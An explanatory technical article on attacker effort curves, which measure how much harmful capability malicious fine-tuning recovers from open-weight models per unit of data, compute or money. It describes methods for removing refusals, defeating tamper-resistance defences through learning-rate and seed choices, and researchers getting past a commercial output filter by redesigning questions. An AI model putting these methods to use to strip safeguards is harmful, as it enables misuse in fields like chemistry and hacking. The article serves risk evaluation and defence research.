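# Attacker effort curves: how fine-tuning compute and data translate into capability gains

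## What an attacker effort curve is

An attacker effort curve plots how much dangerous capability people can get out of an open-weight AI model against how much money, data or computing time they use to train it further. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine how the model behaves. Evaluators draw the curve to estimate what an attacker with given resources could achieve.

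Most safety tests give the released model a set of questions or tasks and report one score. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that such a test covers only the released version, which an attacker can change. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, can remove a model's refusals or raise its skill in one field. Some evaluators therefore now fine-tune the model as an attacker would, which they call malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues did this to OpenAI's gpt-oss, simulating an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget.

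That is a much better test, but it still measures only one level of spending, so it gives little idea of what somebody with a hundredth of the money could do. Small budgets can matter. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised a model's score on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting score, with a budget of 8 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one of the chips that run AI training). They tried both training and using more compute at run time, such as by letting the model attempt a task repeatedly. In the strict sense, an attacker effort curve plots only spending on training, with run-time compute held fixed.

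### Training terms

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a response to imitate, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make that response more likely. The text is split into tokens, pieces a few characters long. Examples are processed in batches. A training step is one update of the parameters, computed from one batch, and an epoch is one pass through all the examples. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) trained on 9,000 examples in batches of eight, which makes 1,125 steps per epoch and 3,375 steps over three epochs. The two extra epochs tripled the number of steps without adding examples, so steps and examples have to be counted separately.

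In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, so it needs no example responses to copy. A grader or a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. One task can generate many attempts, so the number of tasks is a poor guide to how much compute training uses.

Many attackers and most academic testers save money with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original parameters and train small added matrices. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on defending models against harmful reinforcement learning, reports that LoRA updates 1% to 2% of parameters. It also reports that earlier studies typically allowed an attacker up to 250 steps when updating every parameter and 2,000 to 2,500 steps with LoRA. These limits are research conventions, and attackers can exceed them.

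The FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, is the most basic of these units. A training step on a large model with long examples takes far more FLOP than one on a small model with short examples, so total FLOP allows comparisons across hardware and models that step counts don't.

### The curve and its inverse

Call an attack *a* a complete procedure: the data, the training method, the settings and the point at which to stop. Let S(a) be the score of the model that comes out of it. The attacker effort curve is then

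F(c) = max { S(a) : cost(a) ≤ c },

the best score over all attacks that cost at most c. F(0) is the score of the released model with no training at all.

F cannot fall as c rises, because an attacker with $10,000 can run any attack that costs $1,000 and leave the rest unspent. But F can stay flat over a wide range of c, and it can also jump.

Reading the curve the other way gives the cost to threshold, the least spending that reaches a stated score p:

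C(p) = min { c : F(c) ≥ p },

which is infinite if no attack gets there.

Here are two models, A and B, with every number invented. The score runs from 0 to 100.

| Fine-tuning examples, at most | Best score, model A | Best score, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 70 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 70 | 45 |
| 100,000 | 70 | 70 |

Both models score 20 when tested as released and 70 in a thorough worst-case test with 100,000 examples, so they look equally dangerous on either test. But if an expert needs five minutes to write and check one example (also an invented figure), the data for model A takes about a day's work, while the data for model B takes one person more than four years. An angry individual could prepare the data for A. For B, the attacker needs staff or an automatic source of examples, and if such a source exists, the effort drops. A tester who stopped at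 1,000 examples would have reported 28 for B and might have called it safe.

### Why a measured curve is a lower bound

Nobody can try every attack. What an evaluator actually plots is the best score among the attacks tried, and since those are a subset of the possible ones, the measured curve lies on or below the true F at every cost. The measured cost to threshold, correspondingly, is at or above the true one. Both errors flatter the model. (This assumes accurate scores. The highest of many noisy scores is often just a lucky one, and luck can push a measured point above the truth.)

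Here, a defence is training that a developer applies before release to make later harmful fine-tuning fail. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the field's standard requirement that the model should show low harmfulness after "sufficient" steps of fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues object that most papers treat one fixed training budget as sufficient, although an attacker who holds the weights can keep training.

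Researchers applied six defences to each of four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then attacked every combination at three learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each update). They saved 21 checkpoints between step 1 and step 3,375 in each of the 72 defended runs, and scored each checkpoint from 0 to 1 on how useful its answers to harmful requests were. They call the plots of these scores against training steps cost curves. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than at release, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

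Harmfulness did not always rise steadily within a run. On Qwen3-8B with a defence named VAA, again at the highest learning rate, it peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241. F still never falls, because an attacker would keep the checkpoint from the peak. The evaluator should do the same and plot the best score found so far across all runs. In the same run, the model's accuracy on general-knowledge and reasoning questions dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. An attacker wants a model that is both willing and competent, so S should measure both, since a score for willingness alone can rise while the model becomes useless.

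Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their curves. They used one dataset, one training objective and one random seed per run. Their learning rate also warmed up over the first 337 steps, on a schedule meant for the full three epochs, so the early checkpoints do not show the minimum training an attacker would need. Someone who planned for 300 steps from the start would use a shorter schedule and could well get further by step 300. On one model, Zephyr-7B, VAA kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 at every checkpoint, but they decline to call this durable because they tested only three epochs of training.

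One partial check, borrowed from older work on adversarial attacks, is to double the number of iterations and see whether success still rises. If it does, the attack was underpowered; if not, that attack has probably reached its limit, though a different one might do better. Later work can also expose an underestimate. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have brought out previously hidden capabilities in models, sometimes long after release. A measured curve should therefore include the date of measurement.

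### Elicitation and teaching

If one model behaves like A and another like B, the most likely reason is that A already had the capability. Elicitation brings out a capability that a model already has, while teaching gives it one that it lacks. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) stress in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the two cases can start from identical scores, because a hidden capability and an absent one look the same until someone trains the model.

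Donoway and colleagues explain the difference in effort with toy models. In the one for elicitation, the model can already respond to a type of question in 16 ways, but only one suits the task. It might answer "What is 2 + 2?" with the number or with a remark that this is a simple addition problem. A single example that fits only one of the 16 ways removes all the uncertainty, which is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and the score jumps.

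Teaching a model resembles collecting a full set of coupons from cereal boxes. If a task requires n separate pieces of knowledge and each training example shows one at random, seeing them all takes n × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) examples on average, or about 520 for 100 pieces and 7,500 for 1,000. Progress starts even more slowly on questions that need several pieces at once. With 1,000 pieces, 1,000 random examples cover about 63% of them, but the chance that they cover all five pieces a particular question needs is only about 10%. After 3,000 examples, that chance is over 75%. The resulting curve stays near zero at first, then climbs and flattens. An attacker with a well-organised dataset would need fewer examples than random drawing requires, but still at least one per piece.

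To tell the two cases apart in practice, Donoway and colleagues propose a quantity called excess description length, or EDL. Loss, measured in bits, is low when the model gave the right answer a high probability. For each training example, take the loss just before the model trains on it and subtract the finished model's average loss on fresh test examples; then add up the differences:

EDL = Σᵢ (lossᵢ − final test loss).

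The sum estimates how much of what the training data contributed carries over to new cases. It is near zero when the labels are random, no matter how long the model trains. As the dataset grows, EDL per example falls from the start under elicitation, but under teaching it can rise before it falls, because each new piece of information makes the others more useful.

The experiments so far agree with this picture. *Bits That Count* applied EDL across several model families and found that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching for comparable performance, often a few bits in a single example. Donoway and colleagues also report an intervention, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. First training a model on a skill such as multiplication turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. In *Quantifying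 Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. This measures how little of the model has to change, which does not translate directly into examples or FLOP. These studies also used ordinary tasks, such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, so applying their results to weapons-related knowledge is an inference.

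An early jump in the curve can overstate what the attacker gained. A model may have the right answer but lose the mark for formatting it wrongly, and a handful of examples fixes that. The attacker then gains almost nothing, because the released model's score was too low to begin with. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise scoring only the answer itself. A curve can also flatten too early, because small adapters can run out of capacity. *Bits That Count* uses EDL to predict when LoRA will fall behind full fine-tuning, and a curve that relies on LoRA alone may flatten while the capability could still rise.

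### Where the idea came from

The idea of defending a model by raising the attacker's effort is older than attacker effort curves. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) assumed that model weights would become available to everyone, by release or by leak, so developers could not rely on denying access. It proposed raising the compute, data and talent needed for harmful adaptation until an adversary would rather start from scratch.

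They defined two measures, both relative to a model with random parameters. In the notation above, with n for the number of examples and a fixed budget for searching over training settings:

- data advantage at n examples = F_released(n) − F_random(n)
- compute advantage at score p = C_random(p) − C_released(p)

The data advantage is the gap between two effort curves, and the compute advantage is the gap between the amounts of compute needed to reach a threshold, so the two measures already included both parts of the modern definition. For a harmful task, the defender wants both advantages to be zero or less.

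Their experiment measured attacker effort only in data. They used BERT-tiny, a very small language model even then, and a collection of professional biographies. The model was supposed to remain good at identifying a person's profession but become hard to adapt to identifying gender, which stood in for the harmful task. Identifying gender was too easy at first. A randomly initialised model reached over 90% accuracy from 10 examples, so they replaced all the pronouns with neutral ones. Their defence simulated an attacker's fine-tuning inside the training loop and adjusted the model so that the simulated attack failed. They then attacked the model themselves, running 50 fine-tuning trials at each dataset size to find the best settings, and repeated the search six times with different seeds and data. They let the attacker tune those settings on the full evaluation set, which no real attacker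 would have.

At every dataset size, the defended model predicted gender about as well as a randomly initialised one, so pretraining no longer gave the attacker a head start. An older method that tried to erase the information without simulating an attack had no apparent effect. The defence withstood attacks of up to 1,000 steps after simulating only 16, which is encouraging, but the result comes from one easy classification task on a tiny model. Zloczower and colleagues later tested two other defences that simulate the attacker, on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and harmfulness rose in every run. They did not test Henderson and colleagues' method.

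Henderson and colleagues left the compute advantage to future work. *Token Buncher* roughly estimates it for a related comparison, in which the attacker who starts over begins with a pretrained model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. Training that model to comparable harmfulness takes 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours. That is 270 to 1,400 times the compute used by the paper's own fine-tuning attacks, so one such attack takes a little under two GPU-hours.

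## Choosing a unit of effort and an attacker's budget

Zloczower and colleagues measured effort in training steps, Henderson and colleagues counted examples, and *Token Buncher* reports GPU-hours. Plotting these results together requires converting them to a common unit, which depends on details such as the batch size and the average length of an example. The choice of unit also affects which attacks appear to need little effort. Training on fifty examples written by an expert uses very few FLOP, but writing them could take the expert days.

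### Examples, tokens and steps

Counting examples makes sense when preparing the data is most of the attacker's work, but the count can be ambiguous. Wei and colleagues had a model attempt 54 hacking exercises, kept the 33 successful attempts and split them into 181 prompt-response pairs for training. An evaluator could reasonably describe that attack as using 54, 33 or 181 examples. Examples also vary in length, from a single sentence to a transcript of many thousands of tokens.

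Token counts measure the length of the training data but not its quality. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open-weight models on 9.7 million tokens of chemistry data that they had generated with a stronger model. For comparison, they also trained on 14 million tokens of textbooks, which is 44% more text, and the gains were small or negative. Measured in tokens, the textbook attack counts as more effort. Such a weak attack does not affect the attacker effort curve, but an evaluator who had tried only textbooks would have drawn a flat line and could have been falsely reassured.

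Training steps are easy to log, which is probably why papers on defences often use them. But a step count means very little without the batch size. With batches of 16, the 181 pairs make 12 steps per epoch, or about 60 over the five epochs that Wei and colleagues used. With a batch size of one, the same five epochs would take 905 steps and about the same number of FLOP. Multiplying steps by batch size corrects for this and gives the number of examples processed, including repeats. For Zloczower and colleagues, that is 3,375 × 8 = 27,000. But the total is the same whether an attacker wrote 27,000 examples and used each once or wrote 9,000 and used each three times. This matters if examples are expensive, because the second attacker paid a third as much for data.

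### Converting to FLOP

The usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed in training, so that three epochs triple D. To predict a token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which is 2N. Training then works backwards through the model at about twice that cost: 2N to carry the error back from layer to layer, and 2N to work out how each parameter should change.

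The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the same proportionality. The Commission chose training compute as its measure because compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number, though the Commission concedes that it is an imperfect proxy for capability.

Of the four open-weight models that Kaunismaa and colleagues trained, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B closed the largest share of the gap to the stronger model, and its 70 billion parameters make the arithmetic simple. One pass through the 9.7 million tokens takes

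6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (9.7 × 10⁶) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Most of the budgets below are stated in terms of the H100, an Nvidia chip. We assume that an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly 40% of its advertised maximum. The pass then takes about 10,000 seconds, or a little under 3 H100-hours.

The formula needs adjusting in some common cases. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should be the number of active parameters. The larger model in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for any one token, so using the total would overstate the compute by a factor of about 23. For very long examples, 6ND understates the compute because it omits the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones.

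Adapters such as LoRA reduce fine-tuning compute by only about a third, from about 6ND to about 4ND, even though they update very few parameters. The model still has to make predictions and propagate the error back through the frozen layers. Nearly all of the saving comes from not computing updates for the frozen parameters.

Adapters mainly save memory, which a FLOP axis doesn't show. Updating every parameter with a standard optimiser takes around 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model, which fills fourteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The "3 H100-hours" in the worked case would therefore mean about sixteen chips running for eleven minutes. An attacker with only one chip could not do the same run, however long they had, without some memory-saving technique. With LoRA, a few chips are enough, and one may be enough if the attacker also compresses the frozen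 parameters.

Reinforcement learning also requires compute to generate the model's attempts, often called rollouts. Generation takes about 2N FLOP per token and training on the result takes another 6N, so the total is about 8N per token if the attacker trains once on everything. The total rises to 10N if the method also compares each attempt with a frozen copy of the original model, as many do. Attempts the attacker discards still take 2N per token to generate.

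A hypothetical run on gpt-oss-120b with 1,000 tasks, 16 attempts per task and 10,000 tokens per attempt would use 160 million tokens and, at 8N FLOP per token, about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. So 1,000 "examples" on a model with 5.1 billion active parameters need more compute than one pass through the whole chemistry dataset on a 70-billion-parameter model. GPU-hours increase even more than FLOP, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it and may sit idle while the model waits for a web page or a virtual machine.

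### GPU-hours, dollars and shares of training

GPU-hours include idle time, which anyone who rents chips also pays for, but they depend heavily on the chip and the operator's skill. OpenAI reports 2.1 million H100-hours for training gpt-oss-120b. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, this would be 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and dividing by 6 × 5.1 billion gives about 100 trillion training tokens. OpenAI describes the dataset only as "trillions of tokens", so I don't trust this conversion. The chips probably ran well below the assumed rate, as they often do on models of this type.

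Dollars are the only unit in which an evaluator can add up chips, salaries and fees for commercial models. A dollar figure should come with a date and a price list, because prices fall. Wei and colleagues priced 8 H100-hours at under $36 on Amazon's cloud in 2025, or under $4.50 per H100-hour. At that rate, one pass of the worked case costs about $13. Dollar figures are misleading when the attacker doesn't pay the market price, for example a student on a university cluster or a criminal with stolen cloud credentials.

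The last candidate is the attack's compute as a share of the model's original training compute. This adjusts for model size, since training on a fixed amount of data takes more compute on a bigger model. But it also depends on how long the developer trained the model. If two models are the same size and one was trained for twice as long, an identical attack on that model is half the share, although the attacker does the same work.

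Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that fine-tuning raises a language model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the initial training compute. They propose that regulators start counting fine-tuning at 15%. But they also give examples of older instruction-tuned and mathematics models whose test scores rose with less than 10%, and note that fine-tuning has its largest effects on narrow tasks. Dangerous capabilities are often narrow, so 15% is a poor estimate of where an attacker's gains begin.

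### What compute leaves out

In the worked case, three passes through the data would cost under $40 in chip time. Generating the 9.7 million tokens with a commercial model would cost about $145 at an assumed $15 per million. If experts wrote the roughly 5,000 examples at five minutes each (an invented pace), they would need more than 400 hours, or about $21,000 at an assumed wage of $50 an hour. A plot against fine-tuning compute would show all of these attacks at the same point, because they use the same amount of it.

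Safeguards on commercial models can also make data harder to collect without affecting training compute. Kaunismaa and colleagues put their chemistry questions to a system with strict output filters, and it refused 99.92% of them. At that rate, 5,000 answers would take about six million requests. They redesigned their questions and got 4,035 usable examples. Getting past the filter therefore took researchers' time and ingenuity, which are hard to price and which a less capable attacker might not have.

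Training is only part of the compute an attack uses. The self-training attack by Wei and colleagues took 7.1 GPU-hours: 1.68 to collect successful attempts, 4.30 to train and 1.12 to test the result. Counting only training would have missed 39% of the total. That total covers the version trained for five epochs but not a second version they trained for ten.

The first attacker to find good settings may need dozens of runs, including failed ones, while anyone who copies those settings needs one. Henderson and colleagues ran 50 trials at each dataset size, so counting the whole search would multiply their compute by 50. It is best to report both the compute needed to find the attack and the compute needed to repeat it. The second figure is the relevant one after somebody publishes the method or uploads the modified model.

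Reinforcement learning needs environments, meaning tasks that a model can attempt and a program can grade. Wei and colleagues got theirs free from a public benchmark but had to drop 10 of its 100 exercises, seven of them because they relied on servers that no longer worked. A real attacker might have to study a target's systems and build a copy to practise on.

Testing is easy in hacking, where the attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt succeeded. It is much harder in chemistry. Kaunismaa and colleagues had chemical-weapons experts compare 120 pairs of answers to check their automatic grader. An attacker without such experts may not know which of two fine-tuned models is better.

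### Budgets that assessors have assumed

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with "7 figures USD in GPU hours", technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and the ability to collect data in the dangerous field. They assumed this attacker could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They add that assembling some of their datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has, and treat the result as an upper bound on what a novice could gain.

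"Seven figures" can mean anything from $1 million to just under $10 million. At $4.50 an hour, the low end buys about 220,000 H100-hours, or 11% of the 2.1 million used to train gpt-oss-120b, and the high end buys slightly more than the full 2.1 million. An attacker near the high end would have nearly enough money to train a comparable model, so the main obstacles would have to be expertise and data.

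Wei and colleagues chose a budget of 8 H100-hours to show how much an attacker could do with minimal compute. They also barred outside help, including stronger models, partly for a legal reason. If outside knowledge contributed to the harm, it becomes harder to say how much the model itself added. Kaunismaa and colleagues' attacker spends a similar amount on chips but depends on a stronger model, so the two budgets represent quite different attackers.

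The 8 hours also had to cover run-time compute. Self-training left enough for at most three attempts at each exercise, while an attacker who skipped training could make up to 33. An evaluator who reports a total budget should therefore state how the attacker divided it between training and run time.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release of gpt-oss. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published, and OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. In one of the six, it asked OpenAI to clarify its assumptions about compute, machine-learning expertise and data access "for low-resource actors".

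OpenAI responded with the threat model in its paper, and METR counts the recommendation as implemented. That seems generous, because the attacker in that threat model has a seven-figure budget and strong infrastructure, and so is not low-resource. In its account of the exchange, OpenAI mentions added language on low-resource actors, "with future cost estimates flagged for follow-up". The assumption is adequate for a negative result, since if an attacker with millions of dollars cannot reach a threshold, a poorer one using the same methods can't either. It would be of little use after a positive result, when people would want to know whether the capability costs $5 million or $500.

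METR also asked for clear criteria for "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework treats a model as a serious risk. OpenAI first answered that it decides through a holistic process. It later said that it has internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, registered in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders who don't know the threshold cannot use an effort curve to estimate how much effort reaching it would take. METR also notes that better-resourced actors were out of scope, such as a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the weights. An attacker who downloads those weights benefits from that retraining and pays only for any further work.

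A more useful budget would list several resources. A hypothetical budget might include $5,000 of rented chips, 200 hours of work by someone with a biology degree, and paid access to a commercial model, but no private data.

### Budgets written into policy

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which California's legislature passed in 2024, set compute and cost thresholds for fine-tuning. In ETO's copy of the bill, a "covered model" was one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning such a model produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices. An earlier version, described in a California Assembly analysis, had the same compute threshold for fine-tuning but no cost threshold.

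A fine-tuned copy below the threshold counted as a derivative of the original and stayed within the bill's scope. An early draft also covered the attacker's case by counting hazardous capabilities that would appear only after fine-tuning, according to a California Senate analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos report that he questioned in his veto message whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks.

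Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its legal provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models classed as posing systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission chose a relative threshold to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models. It expects few modifications to exceed the threshold at present, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below it.

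The table converts these figures to one scale, using $4.50 per H100-hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The conversions are rough, especially for gpt-oss.

| Budget or threshold | H100-hours | Dollars | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaunismaa and colleagues' dataset, one pass on a 70-billion-parameter model | 2.8 | 13 | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Wei and colleagues | 8 | 36 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| EU substitute figure, ordinary general-purpose model | 23,000 | 104,000 | 3.3 × 10²² |
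| Wallace and colleagues, bottom of range | 220,000 | 1 million | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| EU one-third rule applied to gpt-oss-120b | 700,000 | 3.2 million | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Wallace and colleagues, top of range | 2.2 million | 10 million | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| SB 1047 fine-tuning threshold | 21 million | 94 million | 3 × 10²⁵ |

At these prices, SB 1047's $10 million condition would have had no effect, because any run that met the compute condition of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have cost about $90 million. The richest attacker in the table can afford roughly a ninth of that compute. The lowest European figure is about 8,000 times the compute used in the worked case.

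These thresholds determine who is legally responsible for a modified model, and they are poor estimates of the effort an attacker needs. But the Commission argues that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how modifications using more than a third of the training compute will change a model's systemic risk. One could argue that developers should therefore anticipate smaller modifications in their evaluations, which for a model like gpt-oss-120b would include those using up to about 700,000 H100-hours.

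## Running the fine-tuning experiments behind a curve

After choosing a unit of effort and a maximum budget, the evaluator fine-tunes the model. The evaluator stands in for an attacker who would try hard at every budget, so a single careless run can put a point on the curve far below what the attacker would achieve.

### The test set

The evaluator should finalise the test before training anything and keep three sets of tasks apart: one for training, one for choosing between runs, and one that nobody uses until the choices are final. Wallace and colleagues, for example, trained on high-school, college and uncategorised challenges from hacking competitions, used the public benchmark Cybench to decide when to stop training, and saved the professional-level challenges for the final evaluation. They also dropped a few Cybench challenges that overlapped with their other sets.

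The separate set for choosing matters because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Suppose 20 fine-tuned models would each get half of all possible questions right, and the evaluator tests them on 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 59%, and on fresh questions the winner will fall back to around 50%. (Models that take the same test tend to make similar mistakes, so the real bias is usually smaller.)

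A longer test also reduces the standard error. WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks, has 1,273 biology questions, which bring it down to 1.4 points.

### Starting from a model that does not refuse

OpenAI's released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one long-form biology test because it refused to answer, but after malicious fine-tuning it beat the human experts' score. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains on their biology tests partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater capability. A single curve would therefore overstate how much the model learned from fine-tuning. To separate the two effects, the researchers made a version that refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts, checked that it could still answer general science questions, and reported its results in every experiment.

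If a model refuses a share r of the questions, scoring zero on those, and averages q on the rest, its overall score is (1 − r) × q. For example, a hypothetical model that refuses 80% of questions and averages 50 on the others scores 10. A little fine-tuning that ends the refusals raises the score to 50 without adding any capability. The evaluator should therefore report r at every budget. To measure capability, it is better to give the whole test to a non-refusing version of the model than to use q, because the questions the original model answers may be the easier ones.

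Multiple-choice tests don't always fully solve this problem, even though the evaluator can ignore what the model writes and take the option it gives the highest probability. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) scored models this way in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They trained Zephyr-7B, a 2023 model, to refuse questions about hazardous topics. Its score on the WMDP biology questions dropped from 64.4% to 27.9%, when guessing would give 25%. Fine-tuning on five examples brought it back to 57.3%. Five examples can't teach the answers to hundreds of questions, so the model must still have had most of the knowledge.

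The capability curve should therefore start from the non-refusing version, with the released model's score marked separately. The effort axis should include the work of removing the refusals, but this may be close to zero. Kaunismaa and colleagues found non-refusing versions of all four of their models already available for download. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) also argues for testing open-weight models with and without their safeguards. In July 2025, the month before OpenAI's study of gpt-oss came out, it reported that public documents gave no sign of leading developers doing this thoroughly.

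### Budgets and subsets

Budgets should increase by a constant factor, such as roughly three: 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples. Equal steps of 1,000 would take ten budgets instead of seven to reach 10,000, and would still miss everything below 1,000, where a hidden capability is likely to reappear. Łucki and colleagues started at five examples for a similar reason, to see how quickly the knowledge returned.

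Keeping a constant ratio between budgets also reduces total compute. If each budget is a third of the next, all the smaller budgets together use at most 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2 as much compute as the largest. The evaluator can therefore add many extra runs at the smallest budgets, where results also tend to vary most.

The evaluator should shuffle the full dataset once and take the first 10 examples, the first 30, and so on, so that each subset contains all the smaller ones. The difference between two neighbouring points then comes from the added examples. With separate random draws, the 300-example set might happen to contain better examples than the 1,000-example set. But if the first examples in the shuffled order happen to be poor, they affect every small subset. Repeating the process with two or three different shuffles shows how large this effect is.

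Training on random subsets also understates what an attacker who chooses examples carefully can achieve. Someone who can write only 30 examples will try to write the most useful 30. The evaluator should add at least one hand-picked set at small budgets, or state that the curve assumes random data.

### Tuning at each budget, and the trouble with checkpoints

The best settings depend on the budget. A model may need many passes over 30 examples, and the evaluator has to watch for memorisation, but one or two passes over 10,000 examples may be enough. An evaluator who tunes the settings at 10,000 examples and reuses them at 30 will get a curve that is too low on the left, which makes the attack look harder than it is. The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning also needs to be tested at each budget, because either could work better at a particular one.

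Checkpoints saved during one long run are poor substitutes for separate shorter runs because, as with Zloczower and colleagues' checkpoints, the learning-rate schedule is meant for the full run. After the warm-up, the rate typically decays towards zero at the last step. Large updates improve the model quickly but keep overshooting, and the small updates at the end let it settle. In a 3,000-step run with cosine decay, the learning rate at step 300 is still about 98% of its peak, so a checkpoint saved there has had none of the settling that a run planned for 300 steps would get.

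Such a checkpoint still gives a valid lower bound, but a curve drawn through checkpoints will usually overstate the effort needed to reach a given score, most of all at small budgets.

Dahlgren and Muhamed's (2026) testing framework, *TamperTest*, fine-tunes a model for 500 steps, tests it every 100 steps, multiplies its safety score by its general ability, and takes the area under the resulting curve. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a defence fails early or late in a given attack, but it doesn't show what an attacker limited to 100 steps could achieve. And the area averages over the whole run, while an attacker cares only about the best checkpoint. Wallace and colleagues' plot of biology scores against reinforcement learning steps also comes from a single run.

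If the learning rate stays constant after a short warm-up, a checkpoint at step 300 is the same as a 300-step run, but no checkpoint gets the benefit of learning-rate decay. As a compromise, the evaluator can do one long run at a constant rate and, at each budget, branch off a short run with a decaying rate. This should take much less compute than separate runs, though the evaluator should compare the results with a fully tuned run at one or two budgets.

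There is some direct evidence that the learning-rate schedule matters. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested TAR, a defence meant to stop fine-tuning from restoring weapons knowledge. One of the original attacks on TAR gave erratic results and sometimes failed, but it succeeded consistently when they changed only its schedule, using a longer warm-up and a decay. The defence seemed to work by making the first few updates so large that they wrecked the model, and the longer warm-up avoided this.

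### More data or more passes

Extra passes through the same examples add compute but no new information, and after enough passes the model mostly memorises the examples. The evaluator should vary the number of different examples and the number of passes separately. Each cell in this grid represents a separate run with its own learning rate, and all the scores are invented.

| Different examples | 1 pass | 4 passes | 16 passes |
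|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 31 | 29 |
| 400 | 33 | 41 | 40 |
| 1,600 | 44 | 52 | 53 |

The grid gives two effort curves. For an attacker limited by data, the curve uses the highest score in each row: 31, 41 and 53. For an attacker limited by compute, the evaluator compares cells with the same number of examples processed. At 1,600 examples processed, one pass through 1,600 examples scores 44, four passes through 400 score 41, and 16 passes through 100 score 29. Four passes through 400 examples therefore come close to the top score with a quarter of the data. Someone who tested only 100 examples and kept adding passes would never have seen a score above 31 and might have concluded that the model had reached its limit.

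### Repeating runs

Two runs with identical settings can produce quite different models, because the random seed determines the order of the examples, among other things. Qi and colleagues show how misleading one run can be, after testing two defences on Llama models from 2023 and 2024 with the developers' released models and code.

The code for the first defence, RepNoise, had turned off shuffling, so every repeat gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned it on and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as one without the defence.

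*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced the second defence, TAR, and described it as the first method to hold up under the rigorous testing the paper considered. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the paper's attacks with five seeds each. The paper had reported that two of them failed completely and that the third reached about 45% on the WMDP biology questions. In the new runs, the best of five exceeded 60% for all three attacks, close to the score before the defence. The paper's numbers all fell within the range of the new runs, so they were probably accurate results from seeds that were unlucky for the attacker.

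Suppose an attack works in 30% of runs. A single run will fail 70% of the time, while five runs will include at least one success 83% of the time. Even five failures in a row are weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible with a success rate as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level.

An attacker can run an attack five times with different seeds and keep the best result, so the curve should show the best seed. That point should be plotted at five times the compute of one run if the axis measures compute, but it doesn't move if the axis measures the number of examples, because all five runs use the same data. Plotting the median as well shows what a single run would usually achieve.

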